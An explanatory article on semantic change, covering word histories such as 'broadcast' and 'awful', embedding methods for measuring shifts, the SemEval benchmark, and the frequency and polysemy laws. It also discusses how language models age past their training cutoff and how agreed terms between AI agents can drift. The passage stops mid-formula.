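# Statistical laws of semantic change and the ageing of language models

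## How words change meaning and how language models fall behind

Semantic change is a change over time in what a community of speakers uses a word to mean. Linguists have collected cases of it since the nineteenth century, and since about 2010 researchers have also tried to measure it by computer in large collections of dated text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from large collections of text that end at some date, but people keep using the models for months or years afterwards. This causes difficulty when two AI agents agree on a term and have to apply it much later, after usage, the world or their own software has changed.

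### Words that changed

*Broadcast* was originally a farming word that meant to scatter seed widely over a prepared field. Dictionaries trace its first written use to 1733 or 1744, according to *'Broadcasting' has its roots in agriculture* (2025), an article by the American public radio network NPR. The radio use became common in the early 1920s, after the Pittsburgh station KDKA transmitted the results of the 1920 presidential election. By the end of the 1930s, Americans took the word to mean radio. A sense is one of the distinct things a word can mean, and the dominant sense of *broadcast* had changed. The older sense is still used for scattering grass seed on a lawn.

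The evaluation expressed by *awful* has changed. In Old English the word meant fearsome or awe-inspiring. A late ninth-century translation of Boethius applies it to the name of Rome, which frightened the peoples around Parthia. The modern sense, "very bad", appears in a satirical verse of 1809, according to *awesome / awful* (2025), an article on the website Wordorigins. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) puts the start of the shift before 1800. Such dates depend on judgement, because many sentences from a period of change fit both senses equally well. The Oxford English Dictionary files a letter of 1781 about "awful weather" under the new sense, but the Wordorigins article argues that the weather had frightened the writer, in which case the word would have its old sense.

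A word can also gain a new sense without losing its old ones. According to the dates Hamilton and colleagues use, *call* acquired its telephone sense around 1890, but people still call to each other across a street.

Linguists distinguish more types of semantic change. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, uses Leonard Bloomfield's 1933 classification. In narrowing, a word comes to cover less, as when Old English *mete*, which meant food of any kind, became *meat*, which means only flesh. In broadening, a word comes to cover more, as when *dog*, once the name of a particular breed, became the word for the whole species. These two types matter most for agreements because they change which cases a word applies to.

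### Frequency, polysemy and context

A word's frequency is its share of the running text, and some words are far more frequent than others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) counted the words in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, and found that *the* makes up about 6% of the text, *however* about 0.03%, and *polyphonic* fewer than two words in a million. Anyone tracing a word as rare as *polyphonic* through two centuries has few sentences to work from.

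Some words change meaning far more than others. *Cast* comes from an Old Norse verb for throwing and can mean to mould something, the actors in a play or a hardened bandage, while *cat* has meant much the same thing since Proto-Germanic. Hamilton and colleagues open with this example and propose two statistical laws: frequent words change meaning more slowly, and among equally frequent words, those with more meanings (greater polysemy) change faster. The second law compares words of equal frequency because common words also tend to have more meanings, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of frequency and polysemy.

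To test claims about semantic change by computer, researchers need a stand-in for meaning that a program can count. They use the words that occur around a word, based on the distributional hypothesis that these neighbours reflect its meaning. The idea goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. For example, *broadcast* appears near *seed* and *scatter* in older texts, and near *radio* and *transmit* in later ones. Word embeddings make such differences measurable by representing each word as a list of numbers computed from its neighbours.

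A weakness of the hypothesis is that a word's neighbours can change when its meaning does not. One of the methods that Hamilton and colleagues tried ranked *male* among the ten English words that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, but they judged that its meaning had not changed. Its neighbours changed because writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality.

### What a language model learns, and where its text ends

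A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and a good model gives *blue* or *clear* a high probability and *refrigerator* a very low one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training text well. Developers then usually train the model further to make it a useful assistant.

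A language model's predictions depend heavily on the text it was trained on. Jurafsky and Martin compare simple models trained on Shakespeare with others trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences the two kinds of model generate have nothing in common, and each kind is nearly useless for predicting the text the other was trained on. A gap of a year or two between training and use creates a similar but much milder mismatch.

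A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a cutoff of January 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the company released the model on June 9, 2026 and will not retire it before June 9, 2027. People can therefore still be using it more than sixteen months after its cutoff. A search tool can give the model newer text but does not change its parameters.

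A model's training data can include text written after its stated cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on text that was meant to stop in 1913, but an early version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the answer to a volume of the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. The library records gave the year the series started, so later volumes had passed the date filter.

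Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, adjusted for length by taking the Nth root for a text of N words:

perplexity = P(w1 w2 … wN)^(−1/N)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three words, *red*, *green* and *blue*, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, as if it faced three equally likely choices at each step. A model whose training text was mostly *red* gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. The probability of the test text is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04096, and the perplexity falls to 1.89.

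If fashions change after training and people start to write "blue blue blue blue red", the mostly-red model gives this text a probability of only 0.00008, which makes its perplexity about 6.6. The model with no preferences still has a perplexity of 3, so it now predicts the text better than the model that learned the old habits.

Language models tend to predict text written after their cutoff less well, but a rise in perplexity alone does not show what caused it. New names, topics and writing styles all raise perplexity, even if every word keeps its meaning. Jurafsky and Martin add that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on an actual task.

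Models trained only on old text show the effect of a cutoff in an exaggerated form, but the cutoff doesn't explain every definition that looks outdated. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM for the meaning of *coach*, it described a vehicle drawn by two horses. It defined *matches* as the act of matching and didn't mention lighting a fire. Railway coaches and friction matches were both common well before 1913, and the model's own definition of *train* mentions passenger coaches, so the cutoff doesn't explain these answers. The question happened to bring out one sense of a word that has several, and the researchers note that a different prompt might have brought out another.

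In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model of the same name on texts from 1800 to 1875. It described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They treat such answers as insight into Victorian thought, but that seems generous, since the description may owe more to the model's weakness than to its period. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the same model failed to give a single fully correct answer about historical events from before its own cutoff.

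### Three different things called drift

People use the word *drift* for changes in speakers, changes in the world and changes in a model. These changes have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Semantic change is a change in how speakers use words, and the use of *broadcast* has continued to change. The US Communications Act of 1934 defined broadcasting as "the dissemination of radio communications intended to be received by the public". Today people also use the word for cable channels, streaming services and social media, which fall outside that definition. The media scholar Michael Socolow told NPR that "CNN does not broadcast". The difference between the legal and everyday meanings arose from changes in usage rather than an amendment to the definition.

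When the world changes, a phrase can refer to someone new without changing its meaning. "The president of the United States" was Barack Obama in 2015 and Donald Trump for most of 2017. Kutuzov and colleagues mention this pair as a test item for programs that look for equivalents across time. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that an earlier version of their model, talkie, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, although it was supposed to be trained only on text from before 1931. They counted this as a fault because it meant that later text had leaked into the training data. A model without the leak could have understood every word of the question and still not known the answer.

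The line between these two kinds of change is not perfectly sharp. Kutuzov and colleagues distinguish linguistic drift, a slow change in a word's core meaning, from cultural shifts in its associations, and count both as semantic shifts. Their example of a cultural shift is *Syria*, which still refers to the same country but became associated with war once the conflict there began.

Updating a model changes its parameters and can abruptly change its judgements. Anthropic (2026) gave two generations of its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the same computer-security requests. The older model refused 66.6% of the requests that broke the company's rules, and the newer one refused 84.3%. The older model helped with 88.7% of the sensitive but permitted requests, and the newer one helped with 98.9%. This is only indirect evidence about meaning, because the two models might have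 classified a request the same way but responded differently.

Updated models also tend to be trained on newer text. Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Haiku 5.5. A comparison of the two models therefore mixes the effects of different training methods with those of different periods of English.

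### One agreed term: "high-risk"

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions, which can include instructing other agents. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) imagine a policy agent that instructs an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent applies "high-risk" to any case that gives cause for concern, while the execution agent applies it only to severe ones. The term therefore has a different extension, or set of cases to which it is applied, for each agent.

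In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 payments, the policy agent would count 100 as high-risk, but the execution agent counts only 20 of those, so the other 80 go through without a flag. The mismatch doesn't show in the agents' messages, because both use the agreed term throughout. If the execution agent instead applied the term more broadly than the policy agent, human reviewers would be overwhelmed with routine cases.

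Schoenegger and colleagues point out that such a gap can exist even between agents built from the same model, if they have different additional training or standing instructions. A gap can also develop over time between two agents that start out in perfect agreement, on models with the same cutoff.

Semantic change would occur if bank staff began to call every payment to a first-time recipient "high-risk", whatever the amount. As long as both models stay fixed and nobody tells the agents about the new usage, the agents will keep agreeing with each other while using the term differently from the people they work for. Alternatively, criminals might start using a kind of payment that used to be harmless. "High-risk" would then keep its meaning but should cover more cases. Agents without news of the fraud would miss these cases, and both would probably miss the same ones.

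Updating only the execution agent can make the two agents disagree even if the staff talk as they did before and the criminals do nothing new, because the updated agent may classify some cases differently. If the new model also has a later cutoff, its training data may include the staff's new usage while the policy agent's does not. The execution agent would then be closer to current English but would have departed from the agreement.

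## Measuring a change of meaning from text

Researchers score a word's semantic change by computing an embedding of the word for each of two periods and measuring the distance between the two embeddings. Hamilton and colleagues compared three ways of computing the embeddings, and much of the later work follows their procedure.

### From text to vectors

The procedure starts with text sorted by decade. The largest English collection that Hamilton and colleagues used, from Google Books, has about 850 billion words from 1800 to 1999. The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) has only about 410 million, but its compiler balanced the genres. For each decade, a program counts how often each pair of words occurs within four places of each other.

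Such counts can be informative on their own. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) compares the adjectives that American writers used with *plane* in 1810–1860 and in 1960–2010. *Horizontal* and *vertical* became rarer, and *military* and *American* became more common as the aircraft sense spread.

Raw counts give too much weight to words such as *the*, which occur near almost everything. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a neighbour c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

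PPMI(w, c) = max{ log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] − α, 0 }

Here p(w, c) is the pair's share of all neighbouring pairs, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares of the two words. Suppose *broadcast* has a share of one in 10,000 and *seed* a share of one in 1,000. If words were paired at random, this pair would have a share of one in 10 million. If its actual share is 20 in 10 million, the ratio is 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The constant α lowers every value a little, and the formula replaces negative results with zero. A word's embedding is its row of PPMI values, one for each possible neighbour.

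These rows have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses them. It rewrites the table M of PPMI values as a product of three tables, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strength of each pattern in the data. Hamilton and colleagues kept the 300 strongest patterns, so each word's embedding became a row of 300 numbers in UΣ^γ. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, limits how much the strongest patterns dominate.

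Skip-gram with negative sampling, also known as word2vec, learns the 300 numbers by prediction instead. Each word has two vectors (lists of numbers), one for when it is the word in the middle of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. Training adjusts the vectors to fit

p(c | w) ∝ exp(w · c)

where w · c is the sum of the products of matching entries. Words that often occur together therefore end up with a large w · c. An exact calculation would compare each neighbour with the entire vocabulary at every step. To save time, the program draws a few random words, the "negative samples", and lowers their products with w.

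### Lining up the decades

PPMI rows from two decades are directly comparable because the same column always stands for the same neighbour. The 300 numbers from SVD or skip-gram have no such labels. Only the position of the vectors relative to one another matters, so two decades can have the same arrangement of words turned to different angles. Hamilton and colleagues undo the turn with a method called orthogonal Procrustes:

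R = the Q that minimises ‖Q W(t) − W(t+1)‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

W(t) holds the embeddings of all words in decade t, one per column. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which measures the total mismatch. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between words within a decade. The method thus aligns the whole vocabulary of one decade as closely as possible with that of the next. A word that is still far from its old position after this alignment has moved relative to the others.

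The final score, displacement, is the cosine distance between a word's two vectors a and b:

displacement = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The score is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose *broadcast* has only three possible neighbours, *seed*, *widely* and *radio*, and its vector is (4, 3, 0) in the 1900s and (0, 3, 4) in the 1950s. Both vectors have length 5, and their dot product is 4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 9. The displacement is 1 − 9/(5×5) = 0.64.

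Suppose these are skip-gram vectors, and the training run for the later decade happened to swap the first and third numbers of every word. A word whose meaning had not changed could then also go from (4, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 4) and score 0.64. Procrustes would reverse the swap, because this improves the fit for the whole vocabulary, and the unchanged word's score would fall to 0.

### The tests of 2016

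Hamilton and colleagues tested the methods on 28 known shifts from earlier studies and the Oxford English Dictionary. Each shift was a pair of words that should have moved closer together, such as *broadcast* and *radio*, or further apart, such as *broadcast* and *seed*. On Google Books, skip-gram gave the correct direction for every pair, SVD for 93% and PPMI for 77%. On the smaller COHA, SVD was correct for 96%, skip-gram for 88% and PPMI for 86%, but no method found a statistically significant trend for more than 63% of the pairs. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, and the original figures were higher.

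This test was fairly easy, because the researchers already knew which words to check and random guessing would get half the directions right. In a harder test, they ranked all reasonably common words by their displacement between the 1900s and the 1990s and examined each method's top ten. They used only fiction, because changes in the mix of books had filled the list for all genres with scientific terms. They judged seven of the ten skip-gram words to be genuine shifts, compared with four for SVD and one for PPMI. The genuine shifts included *wanting*, which used to mean "lacking" and came to express desire, and *headed*, which used to refer mainly to the top of a body and now refers to a direction of travel.

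Other words had not changed meaning at all. *Special* and *cover* were in the SVD list and *romance* was in the skip-gram list because novels sometimes have advertisements on their covers, and the program treats the advertisements like the story when it counts neighbouring words. Many of the PPMI words were borderline cases such as *know*, whose contexts had changed along with the general style of fiction.

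With only ten words per method, the gap between seven and four genuine shifts could easily be chance, though the gap between seven and one is less likely to be. Hamilton and colleagues then used skip-gram for the regression behind their two laws.

### One vector for each occurrence

Skip-gram gives *cell* a single vector per decade, which blends its prison, biology and telephone senses. Language models such as ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, can give each occurrence its own vector, called a contextual embedding, which depends on the surrounding sentence. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, trained ELMo on COHA texts from the 1960s to the 2000s and plotted about 7,500 occurrences of *cell*. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, the points formed two loose groups, one for prison cells and one for biological cells. In the 2000s, a third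 group appeared, made up almost entirely of references to mobile phones.

Researchers usually turn such points into a score in one of two ways. Average pairwise distance (APD) is the mean cosine distance d between every occurrence a in the first period and every occurrence b in the second. With n and m occurrences, that is

APD = (1 / (n × m)) × Σ d(a, b), summed over all pairs

Prototype distance (PRT) takes the average vector of each period first and then the distance between the two averages:

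PRT = d(average of all a, average of all b)

*Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) argues that both formulas can hide changes that affect only some of a word's uses. The paper proposes average minimum distance (AMD), which compares each occurrence only with the nearest one in the other period and averages the results in both directions. A symmetric version (SAMD) pairs the occurrences one to one, so none is matched twice.

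The differences are easiest to see with hypothetical words whose senses have vectors at right angles, so that two uses are at distance 0 if they share a sense and 1 if they don't:

| What happens to the word | APD | PRT | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses, half the uses each in both periods | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One sense at first, then 20% of uses in a new sense | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
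| Two senses, going from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.80 |

APD is higher for the word that did not change than for the word that gained a sense, and PRT is close to zero for the word that gained a sense. AMD is zero even when a minor sense takes over, because every use still has a match in the other period. SAMD does well on all three words, but real vectors are much less tidy.

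Real text produces similar errors. Nine of the ten highest APD scores that Kutuzov and colleagues found belonged to words such as *progressive*, whose contexts vary widely in every decade. Seven of the ten highest PRT scores came from bursts of unusual text. *Mg* scored high because COHA includes recipes from the 1990s onwards that list "mg cholesterol", and *banish* scored high because COHA includes almost all of a 1996 novel with a character called Banish. Skip-gram vectors for the same decades did no better, since most of their ten highest-scoring words were names such as *Jessica* and *Clayton*.

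Kutuzov and colleagues suggest also computing the score between two random parts of the text from the same decade. If a word scores as high there as it does between decades, its score is probably due to its varied contexts rather than a change of meaning.

### A benchmark from human judgements

To compare methods fairly, researchers need words for which people have already judged the amount of change. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, provided such words for a competition with 33 teams. They chose two periods each for English (1810–1860 and 1960–2010), German, Swedish and Latin. They picked words that had changed according to historical dictionaries and matched each with a stable word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. The final lists have 31 to 48 words per language.

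Annotators then read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely its two uses were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). With up to 100 sentences from each of the two periods, a single word could have 19,900 pairs, so the annotators rated only a selection. A clustering program then sorted the sentences into groups, keeping, as far as possible, pairs rated 3 or 4 together and pairs rated 1 or 2 apart. Each group counts as one sense. The project took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours of work. Latin has no native speakers, so for each Latin word a single annotator compared the uses with dictionary definitions.

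Schlechtweg and colleagues give each word two scores, which they illustrate with *cell*. In the earlier period, *cell* has 12 uses for a chamber, 18 in biology and none for a phone. In the later period, the counts are 4, 11 and 18. The binary score is 1 because the word has gained a sense. The graded score compares each sense's share of the uses in the two periods. It is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of shares, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no sense appears in both periods, and is about 0.60 for *cell*.

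The binary and graded scores can conflict. One sense of the German word *Eintagsfliege* (mayfly) rose from 12 of 58 uses to 85 of 93, while another fell from 45 to 6. Both senses exist in both periods, so the binary score is 0, but the graded score is 0.66.

For the graded task, a program ranks the words by how much their meaning has changed. Its score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the entry with the best average in 2020 and two later results from *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (Periti and Tahmasebi, 2024).

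| Method | English | German | Swedish | Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram with Procrustes, 2020 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BERT with APD, 2024 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.27 | not tested |
| XL-LEXEME with APD, 2024 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The 2020 winner used nearly the same procedure as Hamilton and colleagues had four years earlier. The contextual methods did worse, which surprised the organisers. XL-LEXEME is a contextual model further trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This is close to the annotators' task, which probably explains much of the model's lead.

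The English figures are not strictly comparable, because Periti and Tahmasebi used a later version of the benchmark with 46 English words instead of 37. Phan-Tat and colleagues report that XL-LEXEME scores 0.76 on the original list. Their own method, which counts only grammatically linked neighbours, scores 0.28, but it lets anyone see which neighbours produced a score. General-purpose language models can also do the task. When Periti and Tahmasebi had GPT-4 rate the English sentence pairs, the resulting ranking scored 0.82, against 0.80 for XL-LEXEME on the same pairs.

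The choice of formula also affects the result. With XL-LEXEME and test words in seven languages, Goworek and Dubossarsky report an average correlation of 0.64 for both APD and PRT, and 0.69 for SAMD on compressed vectors. The 0.69 is the best of 16 combinations of formula and vector type, so part of the gain may be luck. However, SAMD also scored higher than the two older formulas on the uncompressed vectors.

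### Problems with the benchmark

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) reports many errors in the benchmark's texts. Samples of 100 lines contained 212 scanning errors in the earlier Swedish text and 68 in the later German text. The English texts have fewer scanning errors but many wrong word labels. For example, "without landing" is labelled as a use of the noun *land*. Such errors affect the programs, which learn from damaged sentences, and may also affect the human scores.

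The human scores can also miss a change. According to the benchmark, the German noun *Seminar* neither gained nor lost a sense, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course.

A more basic objection is that meanings often change gradually, while the benchmark divides them into separate senses. This matters for agreed terms such as "high-risk". If people slowly began to use it for moderate cases as well as severe ones, annotators might rate the old and new uses as closely related, and the clustering program would then put them in one group. The benchmark would record no change, even though the term had come to cover more cases.

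The word lists are also short, so small differences between methods mean little. By the approximate formula that Phan-Tat and colleagues use, a correlation of 0.5 measured on 37 words is compatible with a true value from about 0.21 to 0.71. Large differences can still be informative. For the 46 English words, the same formula gives non-overlapping ranges of 0.80 to 0.94 for XL-LEXEME and 0.33 to 0.73 for BERT.

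### Searching a whole vocabulary

A benchmark with a few dozen hand-picked words also doesn't test the hardest part of the task, finding the changed words among thousands of others. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, repeated the top-ten test of 2016 on a larger scale. They ranked most of the vocabulary in two collections by estimated change, leaving out names and very rare or very common words, and had people check the top 15. In the SemEval English texts, 12 to 14 of the 15 words had changed meaning, depending on the method. When they compared posts from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017 on a Reddit forum for Liverpool Football Club fans, only 3 to 8 had.

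They also checked where the methods ranked the 15 words in each collection that earlier annotators had rated as most changed. A perfect ranking would put these words at an average position of 8. Without further corrections, the best average position was 351 in the forum posts and 3,405 in the SemEval texts. Some of the words ranked above them in SemEval had also changed, so the SemEval figure probably makes the methods look worse than they are.

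Umarova and colleagues suggest that the SemEval periods, which are more than a century apart, give words more time to change meaning. In a few years of forum posts, most words keep their meaning while the topics change around them, and the methods wrongly count the new contexts as new meanings. Agreements between AI agents are likely to last for months or years, so the forum results better indicate how reliably these methods could detect a change in an agreed term.

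## The laws of conformity and innovation

Linguists had no obvious reason to expect that frequency would slow semantic change, because it speeds up some other kinds of language change and slows others. The sounds of common words wear down faster than those of rare ones, but common words also keep their irregular forms longer, so *went* has never become *goed*. Most evidence about changes in meaning came from studies of a few words at a time, often over very different periods.

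Hamilton and colleagues compared thousands of words decade by decade. They found that frequent words change more slowly, which they call the law of conformity, and that among equally frequent words, those with more meanings change faster, which they call the law of innovation.

### The collections and the words

The study used six collections in four languages:

| Collection | Language | Words of text | Years |
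|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, all genres | English | 850 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, fiction | English | 75 billion | 1800–1999 |
| COHA | English | 410 million | 1810–2009 |
| Google Books | French | 190 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books | German | 43 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books | Chinese | 60 billion | 1950–1999 |

Hamilton and colleagues analysed COHA twice, once with every word form separate and once with forms such as *walk* and *walked* counted as one word. That makes seven sets of results, but four are for English, so they are not seven independent tests.

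Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky took the 10,000 words with the highest average frequency from each collection. They left out stop words such as *the*, and proper nouns, because the contexts of names mostly follow events. To be compared across two decades, a word had to occur at least 500 times in each decade in Google Books, or 100 times in each in COHA. The total came to more than 30,000 words, according to *HistWords*, the project's website. A "rare" word in this study is therefore only rare compared with the rest of the top 10,000, and the laws may not extend to rarer words.

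The study also covers less time than the table suggests. Hamilton and colleagues allowed four decades at the start of each collection for the word vectors to settle and measured change only after that. This leaves about 160 years for most of the collections, but very little for Chinese, which has only five decades of text.

### Scoring polysemy without a dictionary

Hamilton and colleagues estimated polysemy, the number of senses a word has, from the text because dictionaries disagree about it and nobody has compiled sense counts for every decade since 1800. They reasoned that the more meanings a word has, the less often the words it appears with also appear with each other.

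Two words count as neighbours here if their PPMI is above zero, which means that they occur together clearly more often than chance would predict. For a word w with n neighbours, the clustering coefficient C is the share of pairs of neighbours that are also neighbours of each other:

C(w) = (linked pairs of neighbours) / (all pairs of neighbours)

The polysemy score in the paper is this share with a minus sign:

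d(w) = −C(w)

Suppose *postage* has four neighbours: *mail*, *letter*, *stamp* and *envelope*. Four words make six pairs. If five of the pairs are linked, C is 5/6, or 0.83. If *still* also has four neighbours but only one of the six pairs is linked, its C is 1/6, or 0.17. The polysemy scores are −0.83 for *postage* and −0.17 for *still*, so *still* has the higher polysemy.

The minus sign causes a problem in the next step, because the regression uses the logarithm of d, and a negative number has no ordinary logarithm. The formula makes sense if the minus sign goes outside the logarithm, so that "log d" stands for −log C. In the example, −log C is 0.18 for *postage* and 1.79 for *still*. The order of the words stays the same, and every value is zero or positive. Hamilton and colleagues also subtracted the median score of each period, because the typical score varied with the size of the collection.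 They presumably did this after taking logarithms, since subtracting the median from d would leave about half the words with negative scores.

In English fiction, the ten words with the highest scores were *yet*, *always*, *even*, *little*, *called*, *also*, *sometimes*, *great*, *still* and *quite*. The ten with the lowest included *photocopying*, *sweater*, *holster* and *postage*. The low end looks right, but most words at the high end are adverbs that fit into almost any sentence. *Also* has varied neighbours because people can add it to a statement about anything, but it hardly has more meanings than *cast*. Hamilton and colleagues call this bias "slight", which seems too mild for the top of the list. They also point out that scores of this kind correlate with the number of senses in WordNet, a large lexical database.

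The bias matters because the score partly separates adverbs from nouns, and parts of speech may change at different rates. In a companion paper, *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) found that displacement tends to be higher for verbs than for nouns, even after allowing for frequency. The contrast remained when they grouped adjectives and adverbs with the verbs. In the main study they chose not to control for part of speech because it overlaps so much with the polysemy score. Some of the apparent effect of polysemy could therefore be a difference between parts of speech, or verbs could change faster because they have more meanings.

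### The regression

For each word and each pair of consecutive decades, Hamilton and colleagues computed the displacement, which is the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. They report similar results with SVD and skip-gram vectors. They then fitted this equation:

y(w, t) = b_f × log f(w, t) + b_d × log d(w, t) + b_t + z_w + e(w, t)

To get the outcome y, Hamilton and colleagues took the logarithm of the word's displacement between decade t and the next, then standardised the result to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

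On the right, f and d are the word's frequency and polysemy score in decade t. The coefficients b_f and b_d measure how strongly each is related to the displacement that follows. Because the equation includes both variables, b_f describes differences in frequency between words with equal polysemy, and b_d describes differences in polysemy between words with equal frequency.

The term b_t is a separate constant for each decade. Nearly all words seem to move more in some decades, for example because the mix of scanned books changed. The constant absorbs these general movements so they don't count as evidence about frequency or polysemy.

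The term z_w is a constant for each word, called a random intercept. Some words move more, decade after decade, than others of the same frequency and polysemy. Without z_w, the regression would treat 15 measurements of *cast* as coming from 15 unrelated words, and the results would look more certain than they are. The intercepts are "random" because the model assumes that they follow a bell curve around zero instead of estimating each one freely. A regression with both ordinary and random coefficients is called a mixed-effects model. The term e is whatever remains unexplained.

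The data come mostly from comparing different words, so they are much weaker evidence that a particular word's meaning will change more slowly if people start to use it more.

### From coefficients to a power law

If y were simply the logarithm of displacement, undoing the logarithms would turn the sum into a product:

displacement ∝ f^(b_f) × d^(b_d)

Hamilton and colleagues state their result in this form. In one version of the paper, b_f ranges from −1.24 to −0.30 and b_d from 0.08 to 0.53. In another, b_f ranges from −1.4 to −0.3 and b_d from 0.2 to 0.8. In both versions, b_f is negative and b_d is positive in every collection.

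If one word is ten times as frequent as another and equally polysemous, the formula gives the ratio of their displacements as 10^(b_f). With b_f = −0.30, the more frequent word would have half the displacement of the other (10^(−0.30) = 0.50). With b_f = −1.24, it would have about 6% of the other's displacement (10^(−1.24) = 0.06).

However, these ratios leave out the standardisation. If m is the mean of the logged displacements and s is their standard deviation, then

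y = (log displacement − m) / s

To get back to displacement, every coefficient has to be multiplied by s:

displacement ∝ f^(s × b_f) × d^(s × b_d)

If s is 0.5, the exponent for frequency is −0.15 at the weak end of the range and −0.62 at the strong end. A word ten times as frequent as another would then have 71% of the rarer word's displacement at the weak end and 24% at the strong end, compared with 50% and 6% under the simpler reading. The standard deviation can differ between collections, so the same b_f can correspond to different exponents.

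The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a tenfold difference in frequency corresponds to a difference in y of 0.69 standard deviations for the weakest coefficient (0.30 × 2.3) and 2.9 for the strongest. The same conversion applies to the coefficients in *Word Embeddings* (2020), a later retest that also used the normalised logarithm of cosine distance.

*Postage* and *still* differ by about 1.6 in −log C, the measure of polysemy. If the two words were equally frequent, *still* would change faster by 0.13 standard deviations with b_d = 0.08 and by 0.85 with b_d = 0.53. The smaller difference would be hard to notice in any single word.

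The strongest frequency effects come from COHA, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to its size, about a hundredth that of the other collections. With less text, the vector of a rare word depends on few sentences and can shift by chance from one decade to the next, which looks like faster semantic change. The same problem could affect the larger collections to a lesser degree. Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman later found similar effects in shuffled text, in *Outta Control* (2017).

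Hamilton and colleagues also report that frequency and polysemy together explain between 48% and 88% of the variance in rates of change, and conclude that these are perhaps the two most important linguistic factors. Their statistic, marginal R², normally includes the variance explained by every term in the equation except the word intercepts and the residual. It would therefore include the decade constants, so frequency and polysemy alone could explain less. In any case, displacement also contains noise, so explaining its variance is not the same as explaining variance in meaning.

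### Why the effect of polysemy changes sign

Frequent words tend to have more meanings. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf proposed that a word's number of meanings grows with the square root of its frequency, according to *Polysemy and word frequency* (2017). A word 100 times as frequent as another would have about ten times as many meanings.

The rule works much better for groups of words than for individual ones. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) notes that averages over words of similar frequency can support the rule in several languages, while attempts to predict the number of senses of a single word fail badly. These exceptions are useful because no regression could separate the effects of frequency and polysemy if frequency determined polysemy exactly.

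In the collections that Hamilton and colleagues used, the correlation between frequency and the polysemy score was between 0.45 and 0.8. Since frequent words move less, one would expect words with high polysemy scores to move less too. The regression gave the opposite result. A hypothetical set of 100 words shows how this can happen:

| Words | Number | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, few meanings | 40 | 0.30 |
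| Rare, many meanings | 10 | 0.40 |
| Common, few meanings | 10 | 0.10 |
| Common, many meanings | 40 | 0.15 |

Among the rare words, those with many meanings moved more than those with few (0.40 against 0.30), and the same is true among the common words (0.15 against 0.10). But the overall average displacement is lower for the 50 words with many meanings, at (10 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.15) / 50 = 0.20, than for the 50 words with few, at (40 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.10) / 50 = 0.26. The overall averages misleadingly make polysemy appear to slow change because most words with many meanings are common, and common words move little.

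The same reasoning works for the regression. If a researcher leaves frequency out, the estimate for polysemy becomes roughly

b_d + b_f × k

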